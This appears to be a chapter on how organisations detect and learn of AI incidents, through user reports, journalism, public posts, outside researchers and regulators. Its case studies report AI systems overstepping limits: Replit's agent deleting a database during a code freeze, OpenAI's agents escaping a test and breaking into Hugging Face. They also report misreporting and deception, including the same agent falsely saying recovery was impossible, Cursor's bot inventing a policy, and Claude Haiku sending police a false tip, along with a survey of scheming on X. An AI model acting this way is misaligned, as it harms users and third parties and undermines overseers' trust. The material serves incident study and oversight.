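The reporting rate of one in 500 is an assumption, and the conclusions depend heavily on it. At that rate, 16 extra reports mean 8,000 affected people. If one affected person in 50 reports, the total is 800, and if one in 5,000 does, it is 80,000.

Drug safety has the longest record of measuring what share of harms gets reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an estimate that people in the UK formally reported 10% of adverse reactions or fewer, and a review by Hazell and colleagues that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Even severe reactions can go mostly unreported. Over six years, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away, and its national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them, or about 27. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81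 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. The Australian group included other severe reactions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the reporting rate depends at least as much on local habits as on the severity of the harm.

Measuring under-reporting requires counting the same harm in a second way. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for a glaucoma medicine and for artificial tears. It compared the reactions that people volunteered per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions per 10,000 doses used in a study that actively looked for reactions.

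An AI company could do much the same with a survey. Suppose it has a million weekly users, asks 2,000 of them at random whether a wrong answer cost them money that week, and eight say yes. That is 0.4%, or about 4,000 people. If the company received eight such complaints that week, about one affected person in 500 reported the problem. Because only eight people said yes, the real number affected could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 7,900, and the reporting rate from about one in 200 to one in 1,000. Even so, the company would know much more than it could from the complaints alone.

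There seems to be no comparable public figure for an AI product. The closest is Potts and Sudhof's finding that users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of failed ChatGPT conversations, but their study looked for signs within the conversation, not for reports sent to the company. The drug figures may not apply well to AI products. Pressing a thumbs-down button is much easier than filling in a medical form, so people may report small faults in a chatbot more often. But someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to press the button.

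### Cursor's support bot, April 2025

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a programming assistant from the start-up Anysphere, found that the program logged them out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to customer support got a reply from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. eWeek reports that the email described a limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was an AI bot and had made up the policy.

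Cursor had two faults at once, and one of them was in the support bot that received customers' reports of the other. The company's support records may well have shown no sign of a problem, since the bot had answered each email promptly and the questions appeared resolved in the software.

The invented policy also changed what people complained about, because someone who believes a restriction is deliberate is more likely to argue with it or leave than to report a bug. Customers learned the truth only after one of them described the problem on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News and the story spread. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote on Reddit that Cursor had no such policy, that a support bot had given an incorrect answer and that staff were looking into a bug behind the logouts.

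According to CX Network, the correction came three hours later, by which time many customers were threatening to cancel. That is fast for a company's response to a public complaint, but it is unclear how long customers had been emailing the bot before that.

Cursor has since begun labelling support replies written by an AI, according to eWeek. The label warns customers to be sceptical but doesn't help the company find out when the bot next invents a rule. To find out, staff would need to read a sample of the emails the bot handles, or customers would need a way to reach a person. It would also help if the bot quoted a written source for every rule it mentions, because staff could then search for replies without one.

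### Replit's coding agent, July 2025

On 18 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted his entire database. He had been trying a tool from Replit, a company whose agents write software from a description in plain language. The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change a live system. According to Fortune (2025), the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

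Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The Stack quotes him as writing that staff had worked on changes over the weekend. Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Lemkin's report combined what he had seen with what the agent had written. The database was gone. The agent also wrote that it had panicked and that Replit's function for restoring an earlier version would not work in this case, but Lemkin later recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements.

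A company that triages a report like this should take the facts from its own logs, because the customer may be repeating a wrong explanation from the system that failed. The wrong explanation can affect the severity level, since a permanent loss of data is much more serious than one staff can reverse in an hour. It can also delay the repair if the customer believes there is nothing left to recover.

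Lemkin was well known in the software business and had an audience on X. A hobbyist who lost a database and filled in a support form might have waited much longer for an answer. A company that relies on public complaints will tend to hear first about faults that affect prominent customers.

Users sometimes discover a failure that mainly harms other people. Fortune (2026) reports that over a weekend in late July 2026, members of a Reddit channel about Claude found a search phrase that made Google list conversations with the chatbot. The people whose chats appeared had used Claude's "share" feature, which most people use to send a chat to someone they know. Some of the chats reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Most of these people presumably didn't know that strangers could find their chats, so they could not have complained.

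### Hugging Face's intruder, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from routine noise in its security records, and several signs that fitted together revealed the attack. Other AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days.

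Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. Because it didn't know whom to complain to, it reported the attack to the police and told the public.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
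| 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI names its own models as the source |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports a gap of five days between the two public statements, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports about ten days from the intrusion.

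The 17 July entry is the most instructive. OpenAI had read the report of an incident that its own models had caused, and it responded as a possible victim. That was reasonable for a customer, but nobody seems to have asked at that point whether OpenAI could be the attacker, although it was running AI agents on hacking tests at the time. The disclosure gave the weekend of the attack and described thousands of actions by an agent that appeared to use a framework for security research. OpenAI could have searched its own records for traffic to Hugging Face on those dates. This looks easy with hindsight, though as a customer OpenAI would also have had plenty of innocent traffic to sort through.

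The alert of 19 July concerned something else, and OpenAI writes in its technical report that nothing connected it with Hugging Face at the time. When staff followed it up, they found the credentials. The two companies connected their investigations in less than a day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. It is unclear when Hugging Face found that name or whether it obviously pointed to OpenAI. If the disclosure had included such identifying details, OpenAI could have searched for them on 17 July. Victims often have good reason to withhold these details while they investigate, because publishing them also shows an attacker what the victim knows.

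OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own systems, but Hugging Face had made the break-in public three days before the alert. In a later, more self-critical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Even Hugging Face, with its own security team and AI tools, took up to about two days to notice. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed it down. Most organisations are less well equipped. None of the three organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests had noticed, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*.

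### The false tip in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia police had evidence of an AI incident in their records for almost 12 weeks without knowing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a tip at 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal, the page described no suspect, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

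The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. Because it did, detectives avoided a false lead, but nobody in the department was going to read the message. A detective who read it would have found a vague anonymous tip, with no sign that a machine had written it and nobody to ask. Only Anthropic's transcripts showed where the tip came from, so the police could not have reported the incident to Anthropic, and Anthropic had to tell them.

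Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and nine more to tell the police, a total delay that the department called unacceptable. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company stopped the automated test as soon as it found the tip, so the test could not submit more false tips during those nine days. OpenAI, by contrast, contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the credentials.

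On 28 September Anthropic did not know that the tip was in a spam folder, and detectives could have been working on it. This weakens the defence that a slower pace was reasonable because a single message in a spam folder is much less serious than an intruder in live systems. An organisation that discovers it may have misled someone should assume the person is still acting on the false information, at least until it has asked.

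Cases like this one might also be fairly simple to prevent. Web crawlers, the programs that search engines use to read websites, conventionally send their name and a contact address with each request. If an AI agent did the same, a website's owner could block its submissions or write to the company that runs it. This would have helped in Philadelphia, where the model was supposed to be online, but not at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access.

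### Protection for outside researchers

The settled custom in software security is for outsiders who find a flaw to tell the maker privately, allow some time for a repair and then publish. OpenAI followed this custom in July 2026, when it told the maker of a software package about a flaw that OpenAI's models had used to get online.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argue that flaw reporting in AI lags far behind that in software security, and propose three changes. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect. The shared system matters because many flaws affect more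 than one company. For example, a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

A standard form would be useful because a model may misbehave in only some of its answers, whereas a security flaw in ordinary software can usually be reproduced every time. If a flaw appears in 10% of attempts and an employee tries the researcher's prompt five times, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the employee will then probably close the report. The employee would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. A good report therefore gives the number of attempts and failures, along with the model version, settings and date.

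The argument for a safe harbour is that good-faith testing looks like misuse. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to. Terms of service commonly forbid this, and the company may close the researcher's account. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it analysed the July attack. It sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company had to use an open-weight model instead, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives selected defenders freer access. Such programmes help established organisations, but a student or lone researcher may find it harder to get in.

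The most immediate burden of protected disclosure is checking the reports. If a broader programme brings in 500 a week and each takes half an hour to check, the company needs about six full-time staff, however few of the reports turn out to be real. A small firm that rents its model from a large developer may not have six employees. AI has also made it easy to write plausible reports in bulk.

Bad actors could also claim protection, for example by saying they were doing research when a company catches them stealing data. The rules of conduct are meant to prevent this, for instance by requiring researchers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, leave other people's data alone and report promptly. These rules make it easier to tell researchers from bad actors, but they will not settle every case, particularly when a test has damaged something.

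A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. A researcher who wants to test a hospital's note-taking tool might need promises from the hospital, the vendor and the developer of the underlying model, and none of these would bind a public prosecutor or a patient whose records the test exposed.

The hardest question for outside researchers is when to publish a flaw. A software maker can often close a hole completely with one update, but an AI company may have to retrain its model, which can take months and may only make the bad behaviour rarer. If researchers publish on a fixed date, people may still be able to exploit the flaw. If they wait until it has gone, they may wait for ever, and the company has little reason to hurry. A fixed deadline seems right for most flaws, such as invented facts or discrimination, because the public can protect itself once it knows. A deadline is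 much harder to defend for a method that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, because all readers gain from the details is the ability to use them.

### People who do not complain

Researchers can find some failures that no user or victim would report. If hiring software rejects an applicant because of a foreign-sounding name, the applicant sees only their own rejection and may not know that software made the decision. A researcher can submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the results.

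An organisation can use its records to estimate how many of its decisions were wrong, but appeals are a poor guide. Suppose a benefits office uses software that refuses 10,000 claims in a year, 100 people appeal and 60 of them win. People who appeal are not typical, because they knew they could, had the time and thought they had a good case. Their results therefore don't show that only 60 refusals were wrong, or that 60% of all refusals were. If staff recheck 200 refusals at random and find 14 wrong, the estimated error rate is about 7%, or around 700 wrong refusals, give or take a few hundred. On that estimate, only about one in 12 of the people wrongly refused had won an appeal.

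Telling people that an AI system was used in a decision would let more of them complain, but it wouldn't help much when they can't judge whether the decision was right. For example, a patient has no way of knowing that a sepsis alert should have gone off but didn't.

Some users don't report a failure because they benefit from it. If an airline's chatbot grants refunds that the rules don't allow, the customers who get the money have little reason to complain, and the airline will find out from its accounts. Users who liked the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 rated it well and came back more often. For this kind of fault, watching for a surge in complaints can mislead, because reports may fall as the fault gets worse.

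The people who notice a problem are often close to the user. A mother may realise that her son's chatbot is feeding his delusions while he thinks it is the only one who understands him. She is an affected third party with no account, and she can't attach the conversation because it is on his phone. A company that accepts reports only through its app gives her no way to report the problem.

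## Media exposure

People who can't get a company's attention sometimes go to a journalist. In 2025 the family of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old from New Jersey, gave the news agency Reuters the transcripts of his chats with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. The bot had repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and given him an address. In March he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. Reuters published the story on 14 August, 139 days after his death, and the Pulitzer Prizes reprint it in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta declined to comment on the death, so it is unclear when the company learned of it.

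When an organisation learns of an AI incident through the press, it usually gets a reporter's request for comment before the story is published. The time between the request and publication may be its only chance to investigate before customers and politicians start asking the same questions.

### How journalists find failures

Some stories come from inside the company, such as The Information's report on Meta's data exposure and The New York Times' investigation of ChatGPT. Leaked rules are especially useful because they cover situations that people outside the company may not have tried. The AI blogger Simon Willison (2025) called such documents "genuinely some of the best documentation out there" on how to expect these systems to behave.

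Reporters without an inside source can test the product. They can open an account registered to a 14-year-old, ask the same questions many times and keep every answer. As with red teaming, the results don't show how common a failure is.

Information from court files emerges more slowly. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and some of these end up in public filings. Emails that Meta's staff wrote in early 2024 became public in January 2026 through a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Such files can show what a company knew and when, which product tests cannot. Reporters will probably see many more of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state attorneys general announcing lawsuits against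 OpenAI on the same day in October.

The fastest stories begin with a public post, which a reporter can write up the same day. For example, Jason Lemkin wrote on X that Replit's agent had deleted his database.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and minors

On the day it published Wongbandue's story, Reuters also reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which behaviour was acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

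The standards allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false medical information, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, which prohibit sexual role play between adults and minors. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

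A monitor built to enforce these standards would not have flagged the problem. Companies commonly train a classifier on examples that people have labelled by following a rulebook. If the rulebook accepts a romantic message to a 15-year-old, the labellers mark it as acceptable and the classifier learns to allow such messages. Checks against those labels, and evaluations that use the same rules, can accurately measure whether the classifier follows the rules without showing that the rules are wrong.

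Monitoring could have caught some of Meta's failures. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots took part in sexual role play that included graphic descriptions of children's bodies. These conversations presumably broke even the leaked standards, and Meta spokesperson Andy Stone admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Another Reuters report reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes shows that a company's rules can miss much of the harm they are meant to prevent. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the platform's rules. The other 77% broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so software that enforced the rules perfectly would still have missed them.

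A company can look for bad rules by asking people with relevant experience, such as child-safety specialists, to review a sample of conversations without seeing the rulebook. If they object to a conversation that the classifier accepts, it is either a misclassification or a sign that a rule is wrong.

Meta had such specialists, and they objected. In January 2024 its head of child safety policy wrote that letting adults create romantic chatbots that portray minors was neither advisable nor defensible. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Stone told Reuters that New Mexico had picked its documents selectively, and that the documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Whichever account is right, staff had warned about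 sexualised chatbots and minors well over a year before the leak, but Meta removed the passages only after a reporter asked about them.

The day after publication, Josh Hawley (2025), who chairs a US Senate subcommittee on crime, told Meta to preserve all relevant records, including those on personal devices that staff used for work. He gave the company until 19 September to produce every version of the standards, its incident logs and postmortems concerning minors, and documents showing who decided to remove the passages, when and why. Senator Edward Markey also wrote to Meta, citing the Reuters report and a letter he had sent the company about its chatbots in September 2023.

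On 29 August Meta announced temporary changes under which it would train its systems to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm with them, and would limit teenagers' access to some characters (Singh, 2025, *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*). A spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder (2025). In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions altogether until it had built a new version.

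When Reuters published its reports, Meta had not revised its standards on false information or on romantic role play with adults. Reuters had also found nothing in the document that barred chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings, so the messages to Wongbandue apparently complied with the rules. A company that corrects only the passages a reporter has quoted can leave the most damaging rule in place.

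### What to do before answering a reporter

A reporter's questions normally go to the press office, which can't tell whether a chatbot gave a particular answer. Reuters sent Meta its questions less than two weeks before publication, and a reporter following a spreading post may allow only a few hours. The press office should therefore ask at once for the exact prompts and answers, the time, and the type of account, and pass them to the people who run the system. Reporters may withhold some of this to protect a source, but staff can search stored transcripts even if they have only one quoted sentence.

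Staff should save the evidence before they repair anything, because the repair may destroy it.

| What to save | How it can disappear |
|---|---|
| The conversations the reporter describes | The system deletes old transcripts automatically |
| The model version and its standing instructions | The next update replaces them |
| The settings of the content filters | An engineer tightens them after hearing of the question |
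| The written rules in force at the time | Someone edits the document |
| The results of the company's own tests | Staff try the prompt on their phones and keep no record |

Meta deleted the passages within days of the questions. Soon afterwards Hawley demanded every version, which a company could supply only if it had kept the old text.

Next, staff should try to reproduce the failure. Suppose a reporter says that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer in three out of 20 attempts. If staff run the same prompt 20 times and see nothing wrong, that is not enough to deny the story. By the rule of three, 20 clean attempts show only that the failure rate is probably below 15%, which is the rate the reporter found.

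A hundred attempts without a failure would be more informative. They would suggest that the failure rate is below about 3%. At 3%, a reporter would see three or more failures in 20 attempts only about one time in 50. The reporter could still be right, because staff may have tested a newer version of the model, or used an adult's account when the reporter used a teenager's. Staff should check for such differences before they tell the reporter that the failure does not happen.

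Staff also need to find out whether anyone in the company already knew. The answer may be in customer complaints, red-team reports, staff messages or earlier news stories. At Meta, such a search could have turned up the Journal's report and the objections of its own safety staff. If a company says it has only just learned of a problem, court files may contradict it a year later. Stone called the passages erroneous, which was already hard to reconcile with the document's list of the departments that had approved it.

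If the company can't finish its checks before the deadline, it can tell the reporter what it has confirmed and what it is still checking. It can switch off a feature that is hurting people before it has finished writing a statement.

### Grok and the images on X

In early January 2026, Reuters questioned X, Elon Musk's social network, about its chatbot Grok, which users had been asking to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexualised poses. X dismissed the criticism as lies by outdated media, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. Many of the altered images appeared in public posts, so outsiders could count them.

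Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics analysed about 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images. Some 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini, an AI model, estimated the ages, so the 2% could be too high or too low. X had the same posts and could have done this analysis itself.

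Authorities reacted within days. By 5 January a spokesman for the European Commission had called the content illegal, French ministers had complained to prosecutors, and India's government had demanded an explanation. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that the British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

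X's first public statement put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the company's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. But deliberate misuse can still be an AI incident under Perset and Aranda's definition. The distinction also affects the remedy, because banning users one at a time doesn't stop others from making the same request, whereas a filter that refuses to undress real people stops most of them.

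In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the three annual risk reports that X had published under the Act. None of them mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the company chose to remove Grok's safeguards or not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This is an opinion article, and outsiders can't easily prove a motive, but anyone can check what the risk reports left out. If Vergnolle is right, X had little to detect, because Grok was doing what the company had let it do. The news coverage mattered because it reached authorities that could put pressure on X.

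### Which failures become news

Most AI failures never get media attention. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a case must pass to enter a public database. The first four (detection, attribution to AI, recording and disclosure) resemble the steps by which an organisation learns of a failure. The database must then pick up the report (capture), and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

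The Grok images easily reached the press because they were public, they came from a named chatbot, and some showed celebrities and politicians. Meta's standards could have stayed secret for years without a leak. Wongbandue's death could be linked to a chatbot only because his family had the transcripts, and without them it would have looked like an old man's fall in a car park.

The case of the imagined credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes would probably not get past detection or attribution. A case must pass all six filters to enter the database, so even small disadvantages at each one compound. Suppose one kind of case has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another has a 60% chance. The first enters the database 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and the second 4.7% of the time (0.6⁶). A one-third lower chance at each filter therefore makes the second kind about 11 times less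 likely to appear.

Mengesha and colleagues place some cases in between, such as algorithmic bias exposed through lawsuits, faults found by academic surveys, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

Which incidents enter the AI Incident Database depends on a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they have come across in articles, so a case usually has to interest a journalist and then a volunteer. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically, but it groups articles over four days, so a follow-up story published a month later can appear as a new incident.

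Incident records can miss the vast majority of cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, a few of which covered many cases. So for an organisation, a lack of news coverage is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

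### Searching public posts

Researchers can search public posts themselves instead of relying on what journalists consider newsworthy. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild* to look for what they call scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as an AI agent ignoring an order to stop.

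Critics say news-based databases are incomplete and slow. Reporters prefer novel and emotional stories with a measurable harm, such as a death, so technical incidents without a victim seldom make the news. Reports can also take days, weeks or months to appear, whereas an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes.

The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI along with either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock or fear. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat, because they wanted transcripts, not just opinions. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The researchers then merged posts about the same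 event.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum for inclusion, which covers partial evidence, minor behaviour and cases with some doubt about credibility. A minimum of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would have left 30. The only incident to score 8 involved an AI agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

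The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first model grew only 1.7-fold. Classification errors by the second model are unlikely to explain the rise. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were mistakes, the same error rate would have produced only about 112 in the last month. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also compared the model's scores on 52 posts with those of two experts. The model agreed with the experts' joint verdict slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

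The rise doesn't show that AI systems became more deceptive. Several new agents came out during those five months and many more people were using them, so there were more opportunities for something to go wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and that people may also have become more willing to post good evidence. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many times people used the agents. It is also often unclear whether an agent that deleted files was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood an instruction.

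Posts also give a biased sample of incidents. People on X are more likely than average to work in technology, so the search finds many incidents involving coding agents and few involving hospital tools. Confidentiality may prevent professionals from publishing transcripts. Searching posts doesn't depend on a journalist's interest, but someone must still notice the harm and be willing to publish it. Even so, the search found many incidents that news-based collections had missed. Only a small fraction of the incidents it found were in the AI Incident Database.

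Any company can run a similar search for its own products, and it can check the results better than outsiders can. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to judge from a screenshot whether a conversation was real, and screenshots are easy to fake. The company can look for the conversation in its stored transcripts, though a missing transcript proves that the screenshot is fake only if the company keeps every transcript.

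## Regulatory inquiries and legal reporting deadlines

Regulators also learn of incidents from the news. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, after a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists the source of the inquiry as "Media Reports" and records no complaints from the public or reports from the manufacturer.

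A regulator's inquiry usually reaches an organisation after somebody else has noticed the failure. Unlike a customer or a journalist, the regulator can often force the organisation to answer. Some laws also require organisations to report certain incidents themselves, within a fixed number of hours or days.

### How an authority comes to ask

An authority that collects complaints about many companies can see a pattern that no single company could. Suppose ten firms build health chatbots on the same model, and each averages one complaint a month about wrong dosage advice. An update makes the advice worse, and the next month each firm gets two. Each firm would get two or more by chance in about one month in four, so none has much reason to look further. If all the complaints go to one authority, it gets 20 instead of the usual ten, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about one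 month in 290.

This only works if people complain to the authority. When NHTSA opened an earlier inquiry into Waymo in May 2024, it had enough reports to act on: 22, including 17 collisions, according to CNA's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. It had no reports in the school bus case.

Regulators also learn of incidents from reports that companies must file. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that same day about the child's minor injuries, and filed the report required by a standing order on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows that the agency opened an inquiry that day. The order may not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why NHTSA learned of the Atlanta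 case from the media.

Other public bodies also pass on what they know. In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about the district's buses. Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office, who had heard about the letter, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school times as the district wanted, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

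### Requests, investigations and subpoenas

The names of these instruments do not reliably indicate whether a company must respond. An "information request" from NHTSA is compulsory, while the opening of an investigation sounds more serious but does not by itself require the company to answer anything.

| Instrument | Example | What the recipient must do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
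| Informal question | NHTSA's email to Waymo, 24 November 2025 | Nothing by a fixed date | The authority can send a compulsory request |
| Opening of an investigation | NHTSA's inquiry of 17 October 2025 | Keep relevant records | Destroying records to obstruct a US federal investigation is a crime |
| Information request | NHTSA's letter to Waymo, 3 December 2025 | Answer 12 numbered requests and supply documents by 20 January 2026 | Daily fines or a court order |
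| Civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena | The Federal Trade Commission's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, October 2026 | Supply documents, written answers or testimony | The commission can ask a federal court to enforce the demand |

US courts expect a company to suspend routine deletion of records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit or an inquiry, which can be before a regulator or claimant contacts it. A company whose system deletes transcripts after 30 days therefore needs someone who can switch the deletion off the same day.

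NHTSA's December letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), shows what answering a regulator's inquiry can involve. It asks for every complaint, field report, lawsuit and traffic ticket from the previous three years that may relate to school buses. For each incident, Waymo had to supply the software version, the location, and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. The letter defines "document" to include drafts, diaries and backup tapes. It also asks how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate of violations.

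One of the questions required Waymo to state how it first learned of each incident, including the reporting route for a complaint and the internal process for anything its staff had found. An organisation that records the channel in a table when each report comes in can look up the answer instead of reconstructing it from old emails.

Waymo could withhold legal advice, but only if it listed each document with its date, subject, author and recipients. It could ask NHTSA to keep commercial secrets confidential, but it had to supply a redacted version for the public. If it needed more time, it still had to send whatever it had by the original date. The fines run to $27,874 a day for each violation, or about $836,000 for a single violation lasting 30 days. That is not much for a subsidiary of Alphabet, and the threat of a court order or a forced recall probably matters more.

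### Waymo and the school buses

Several people and organisations had evidence of the problem by the time NHTSA opened its inquiry.

| When | Who held the evidence | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| From May 2025 | Atlanta's public schools | Records of passings, which reached nine by January 2026 |
| From 19 August 2025, the first day of term | Austin's school district | Film from cameras on its buses, which showed 12 passings by October |
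| 22 September 2025 | A member of the public in Atlanta | Phone video of the car that drove around the bus |
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo | A record of a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on |
| From 25 September 2025 | Waymo | Traffic tickets, 12 of which it later linked to the fault |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA | One media report |

The Atlanta figure comes from Education Week (2026). Waymo's entries come from its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The report doesn't make clear whether the event Waymo recorded on 22 September was the one in the phone video or another on the same day.

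According to that account, the fault came from an interaction between an old feature and a new release. Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what others on the road will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on past the flashing lights. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in passings. Waymo doesn't give the exact date, so it is unclear whether they found it before NHTSA opened its inquiry.

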